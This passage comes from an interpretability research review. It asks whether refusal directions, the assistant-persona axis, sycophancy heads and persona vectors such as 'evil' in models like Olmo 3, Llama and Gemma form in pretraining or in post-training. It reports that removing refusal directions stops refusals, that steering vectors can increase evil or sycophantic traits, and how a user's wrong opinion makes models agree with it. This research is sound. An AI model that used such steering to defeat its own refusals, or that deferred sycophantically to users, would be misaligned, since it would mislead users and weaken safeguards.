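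LLaMA 1's training data predates ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so the model can't have learned from ChatGPT's answers. The base model still refused about half of the harmful requests, which is good evidence that a model can learn to refuse without training on a modern chatbot's answers. But its refusals were short and blunt, and it often claimed not to understand the request or not to know how to help. Removing the refusal direction didn't stop these refusals. In Vicuna 7B, a chat model built from LLaMA 1, removing the chat model's own refusal direction stopped refusals, but removing the base model's direction did not.

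The evidence for a shared mechanism comes from Qwen and Gemma, which may have been trained on chatbot text. The mechanism looks different in LLaMA 1, which couldn't have been trained on ChatGPT's output. We would expect this pattern if dialogue in the base model's data had created the shared mechanism. Alibaba has said that it included instruction data in the pretraining of its early Qwen models, and Qwen's base model handled the chat template well, which suggests that its training data included the format. We don't know whether Gemma's included chatbot text. Three models are too few to be conclusive, and Kissane and colleagues point out that LLaMA 1 is also less capable than the other two.

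A base model's refusal rate also depends heavily on the prompt. In the discussion below the post, one participant reports that Pythia 12B, another model from before assistant transcripts were common, refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt contained only "User" and "Assistant" labels. When the prompt included a sentence describing a helpful and polite assistant, the model refused all of them, though many of the refusals were again claims of incompetence. Since the prompt alone can change the rate this much, a difference in refusal rates between two base models isn't a reliable sign that one of them saw more dialogue.

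Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, tested whether refusal directions transfer between the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B. A direction from a post-trained model could control refusal in the base model, as Kissane and colleagues had found. A direction from the base model had only a limited effect on the post-trained model, so the post-trained models did not depend much on the refusal signal that the base models had used.

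In the same study, the direction that separates true from false statements was very similar in the base and post-trained models, and interventions with it transferred well. The places where Llama 3.1 8B stored facts also barely changed, with correlations of at least 0.98 between the base and chat versions on all seven datasets. Post-training therefore changes some directions less than it changes the refusal direction. Llama's exposure to dialogue is unknown, but a model hardly needs assistant dialogue to learn which country a city is in.

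#### Refusal in Olmo 3

Olmo 3 is a better test case because its base model is known to have trained on dialogue. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, computed a refusal direction in the 7-billion-parameter base model and another in its chat version. The two directions were weakly similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.155. This is more than chance, since two random directions would score about 0.012 and a stricter baseline, matched to how the activations vary, rarely exceeds 0.070. Noise can't explain the weak similarity, because directions computed from separate halves of the prompts agreed almost perfectly.

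The same study also tracked directions for moral content, computed from stories, fables and ethical judgments. These reached a similarity of 0.999 with their final form by the end of base training. Supervised fine-tuning then rotated them by about 40 degrees, to a similarity of 0.757, and the later stages left them there. The two refusal directions are about 81 degrees apart, so the ordinary rotation from fine-tuning probably doesn't fully explain the gap. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that post-training built the refusal mechanism largely from scratch.

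If this is right, it weakens the worry about dialogue in the base model's training data, at least for refusal. Olmo 3 was trained on more than a million conversations in mid-training and still lacked the chat model's refusal direction. Researchers would need to check how many of those conversations contained refusals, since a model can't learn much about refusing from examples in which the assistant always helps.

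The study also measured 13 checkpoints from late in base training. The base model's direction was still settling into its final form, but its similarity to the chat model's direction stayed between 0.139 and 0.155. All 13 checkpoints come from the long-document stage, which follows mid-training, so they don't show what mid-training did. If dialogue created the weak resemblance, it did so before the first of these checkpoints.

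There are also reasons to doubt that the mechanism is as new as the cosine suggests:

- The chat model's direction comes from a template token just before the assistant's reply, so it may be an existing signal that post-training moved to that token and represented differently.
- The base model's direction may represent something else. A model that rarely refuses can still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and subtracting the two averages would then give a direction for harm. The base model's direction does overlap more with moral content than the chat model's does (0.33 against 0.14).
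- Two directions can be far apart and still have similar effects, as the persona vectors discussed below show.

A direct test would be to add the base model's direction to the chat model and check whether the chat model then refuses more often. Du, Li and colleagues' results for other models suggest that the effect would be small. Researchers should then repeat the test with a direction from the end of Olmo 3's first training stage, before the developers added dialogue.

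*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) shows roughly when the change happens by comparing an OLMo base model with four post-trained checkpoints on 60 harmful requests. The base model refused few of them, and removing its refusal direction made a negligible difference. All four later checkpoints refused nearly every request, and their refusal directions were closely aligned with the final model's from supervised fine-tuning onward. The OLMo base model also refused far less often than Kissane and colleagues' base models, which refused 48% of requests. This is another reason not to treat base models as interchangeable.

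### The assistant persona

The Assistant Axis, introduced in the first section, is the direction in a model's activations that tracks how closely the model keeps to its assistant character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found it by asking chat models to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and to answer the same 240 questions in each. For each role, they averaged the model's activations over its answers. The axis is the average for the model's default answers minus the average across the roles it fully adopted.

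To test whether the axis existed before post-training, the researchers took it from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the activations of the corresponding base models. The base models then completed openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", 400 times for each combination of opening and steering strength.

Steering toward the assistant end made both models describe supportive and professional work, such as therapy and consulting, more often and religious or spiritual purposes less often. The traits they described were also more agreeable, such as "friendly" and "helpful". Lu and colleagues concluded that the axis comes mainly from helpful, harmless human characters in the base model, and that post-training adds associations such as being an AI.

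The experiment shows that the direction already had an effect in the base models, where steering with it produced descriptions resembling a helpful person. This is some evidence that the base models learned the direction from ordinary text. If they had learned it mostly from chatbot conversations, we might expect steering to produce descriptions of a chatbot.

However, the openings made such descriptions unlikely. People write almost all sentences that begin "My job is to", so a base model will probably continue with a human job even if it has also learned an assistant character. A fairer test would include openings that suit both a human and an assistant, such as a plain-text question followed by the start of an answer. It is not known how much dialogue either base model was trained on, so even a result with no trace of a chatbot would not show how much that earlier dialogue had shaped the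 direction.

Lu and colleagues also compared the base and chat versions of Gemma directly. They gave the base model the answers the chat model had written in each role, averaged its activations for each role, and looked for the main ways the roles differed. The three largest differences had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with their counterparts in the chat model. In both versions, the largest difference separated roles like engineer from roles like bard, and the default assistant fell near the engineer end.

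These numbers are high partly because both models read the same text. They show that Gemma's base model can distinguish a bard's style from an analyst's and represents the difference much as the chat model does. A model could learn that distinction from novels and business reports. The comparison measures only whether a model recognizes an assistant's reply, not whether it is disposed to write one. Laubrock's hybrids of base and fine-tuned models, described in the previous section, also suggest that post-training can change how a model uses information without much change in how it represents the text.

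OLMo 2 would be a good model for repeating the steering experiment, because its base model has no dialogue listed in its training data. If the axis from OLMo 2's chat version also made the base model describe itself as a therapist or consultant, deliberate dialogue training couldn't be the reason. Running the experiment on Olmo 3 before and after mid-training would show whether dialogue strengthens the effect or makes the self-descriptions more like a chatbot's.

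### Sycophantic agreement

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, also introduced in the first section, traces how a user's wrong opinion changes a model's answer. It uses multiple-choice science questions that the model answers correctly until the prompt states a wrong answer. The researchers run both versions of the prompt, copy the output of one attention head from the plain run into the run with the wrong opinion, and measure how far the model moves back toward the right answer:

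$$\text{effect} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{opinion}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}} - \Delta_{\text{opinion}}}$$

Each $\Delta$ is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one. Suppose $\Delta$ is 4 in the plain run and −2 in the run with the wrong opinion. If copying one head's output raises $\Delta$ to −1.4, the effect is 0.6 / 6 = 0.1, so the head accounts for a tenth of the shift.

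In Llama 3.1 8B's chat version, heads in the first 17 layers carry the stated opinion, and heads in later layers retrieve the answer. The researchers repeated the experiment on the base model to see whether post-training had created either group:

| | Early heads (carry the opinion) | Late heads (retrieve the answer) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared among the ten strongest in each version | 7 | 9 |
| Correlation of effects between versions | 0.68 | 0.96 |
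| Slope of chat effects on base effects | 1.33 | 1.01 |

Both groups were therefore largely in place before post-training, which amplified the early heads and left the late ones almost unchanged.

This comparison controls for wording more carefully than most. The original prompts had the user say "I believe the answer is", which assumes that the model knows who "I" refers to in a chat. The base model might not, so the researchers gave it a bare statement, such as "The answer is (B)", and then tested the chat model with the same statement. A difference in wording therefore can't explain the results in the table, but a difference in format could, because only the chat model's prompt used a chat template.

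The amplification may also be smaller than it looks. The more than twofold increase mentioned in the first section covers only the ten early heads that are strongest in the chat model. Choosing heads this way favors those that happened to score high in that model, which exaggerates the gap. The slope of 1.33, calculated from all the early heads, suggests a smaller increase. The late heads show little sign of this problem, probably because their effects are so similar in the two models.

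The neutral wording makes it harder to say what the base model's heads do. The prompt contains a claim followed by "The answer is (", with no user and no opinion. Ordinary documents often repeat earlier statements, so training on them should teach a base model to repeat an earlier answer. That could explain the shared heads without any dialogue in the training data. The base model could also have a general mechanism for reusing stated answers, which post-training turned into deference to users.

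The researchers ruled out simple copying in the chat model. None of its ten strongest opinion heads met their criteria for a head that copies repeated text, and eight of the ten were also among the strongest when the user described the wrong answer without naming it (for example, "the lightest and most abundant element" for hydrogen). Running the same tests on the base model would show whether its heads also respond to the meaning of a claim or mostly to the repeated words.

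Llama 3.1's exposure to dialogue is unknown, so the study can't establish where the heads came from. But the study's base-model prompts are plain text, so researchers could easily run them on earlier checkpoints, such as Olmo 3 before and after mid-training. If the early heads were equally strong at both points, dialogue in mid-training would be an unlikely source. The researchers would need to choose questions that both checkpoints answer correctly, because a model can be persuaded to drop a correct answer only if it would otherwise give one.

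### Traits that form long before mid-training

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* provides the strongest evidence against worrying too much about earlier dialogue. It follows four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) through 17 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B. The researchers extracted working directions for them within the first 0.22% of pretraining, after roughly 13 billion tokens. Olmo 3's developers added dialogue only after 5.9 trillion tokens, more than 400 times as many.

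Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers described a character instead of telling the model how to behave. In one prompt, a man called Alex wants to cause harm, and in the contrasting prompt he wants to help people. Both prompts then describe a situation, such as Alex finding his neighbor's lost wallet. A second language model scored each continuation for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers kept only those that passed both checks. The persona vector is the average activation over the continuations that show the trait, minus the average over those that show its opposite.

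Adding vectors from early checkpoints to the finished chat model, in its normal chat format, also made its answers express the trait more strongly. Vectors from later checkpoints generally had larger effects. This test has an advantage over the comparison of refusal directions in Olmo 3 because it measures what a direction does in the chat model and doesn't require the direction to be the same there.

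The early directions were quite different from the later ones. At the earliest usable checkpoint, the cosine similarity with the direction at the end of base training was only about 0.3. We can write such a direction as

$$\hat{v}_{\text{early}} \approx 0.3\,\hat{v}_{\text{final}} + 0.95\,\hat{u}$$

where $\hat{u}$ is perpendicular to the final direction and every vector has length 1. Less than a tenth of the early direction's squared length lies along the final one. That small part may be enough to steer the model, or $\hat{u}$ may carry an earlier version of the trait that the model can still use. Either way, a low cosine similarity doesn't show that a later stage built a mechanism from nothing.

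Other results in the study support this. The researchers extracted three vectors for evil from Olmo 3's finished base model, one each from descriptions of Alex, short dialogues and stories. Every pair had a cosine similarity below 0.5, yet each vector on average made the model's continuations more evil in all three kinds of text.

The traits developed at different times. After 12 billion tokens, the model could be steered toward evil about as easily as at any later point, while humor had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. During post-training, supervised fine-tuning suppressed only impoliteness. The evil and sycophantic vectors lost much of their effect during preference optimization, and reinforcement learning had little further effect. A trait can therefore form early in pretraining even though a late stage of training determines how much of it users see.

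#### What the early vectors rule out

These four traits in Olmo 3 can't have come originally from dialogue data that the developers added deliberately, because they hadn't added any yet. The model may have seen some chatbot text on web pages by then, but that would be an odd source for cruelty and rudeness, which are common in fiction and online arguments. Reblitz-Richardson's study found a similar result for moral content. The directions for it already had a similarity of 0.869 with their final form at step 1,000 of pretraining, after about 4 billion tokens.

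These results don't establish the same for concepts that are specific to an assistant. Novels contain cruel and flattering people, and the prompts about Alex draw on this kind of text. The chat-only latents in Gemma respond to different things, such as a question about the model's own experiences, a request for information it can't look up, or a refusal it has just given. Ordinary text rarely shows a language model answering a user. A sycophancy vector based on a man who flatters his friends may share something with a chatbot's deference to its users, but the two needn't be the same.

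The study shows that $P$, a trait's strength before training on dialogue, is above zero. That training could still have made the trait stronger or tied it to the assistant's role.

The results for Apertus-8B are also a reason for some caution. All four traits were present at its earliest available checkpoint, after 210 billion tokens (1.4% of pretraining). But vectors for evil taken from checkpoints before 13 trillion of its 15 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the chat version, while those for impoliteness and sycophancy mostly kept working. Something in the last part of base training or in post-training seems to have changed how Apertus represents evil. The study doesn't identify the cause, which could as easily be a new data mix or a falling learning rate as dialogue.

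Researchers could adapt the method to concepts that do depend on an assistant. They might describe a computer program called Alex that answers questions from the public, and contrast a version that admits when it can't look something up with one that makes up an answer. If a vector from before mid-training produced the same contrast in the chat model, the concept would come at least partly from ordinary text, perhaps science fiction. If only vectors from after mid-training produced it, dialogue would be one possible source.

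### What would decide each claim

For each main claim, the table lists the checkpoints it is based on, the other explanation the study leaves open, and an experiment that could decide between the two. "Before mid-training" means the last checkpoint from Olmo 3's first training stage. If a result changes between that checkpoint and the released base model, researchers would also need a control model that had the same mid-training without dialogue.

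| Claim | Reference | Remaining alternative | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models can learn to refuse from ordinary text | LLaMA 1 7B and Pythia 12B, from before ChatGPT | Many of the refusals are claims of incompetence, unrelated to harm | Compare refusals of harmful requests with refusals of equally difficult harmless ones |
| Base and chat models share a refusal mechanism | Released base models of Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B | The base models learned it from dialogue or instruction data | Add and remove the chat model's direction in Olmo 3 before and after mid-training |
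| Post-training built refusal largely from scratch | Olmo 3 Base, after mid-training | An existing mechanism moved to template tokens | Steer the chat model with the base model's direction, and compare directions at matching positions |
| The assistant persona mainly inherits human characters | Released base models of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B | The base models learned an assistant character that the human openings didn't bring out | Steer OLMo 2's base model, and Olmo 3 before and after mid-training, with openings that also suit a chatbot |
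| The heads behind sycophantic agreement predate post-training | Released base model of Llama 3.1 8B | Earlier dialogue shaped them, or they reuse any stated answer | Run the plain-text prompts on Olmo 3 before and after mid-training, including wrong answers that the prompt only describes |
| Four character traits form early in pretraining | 17 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, most from before mid-training | Dialogue later strengthened the traits or tied them to the assistant | Compare how strongly vectors from a dialogue-trained model and a matched control steer the same chat model |
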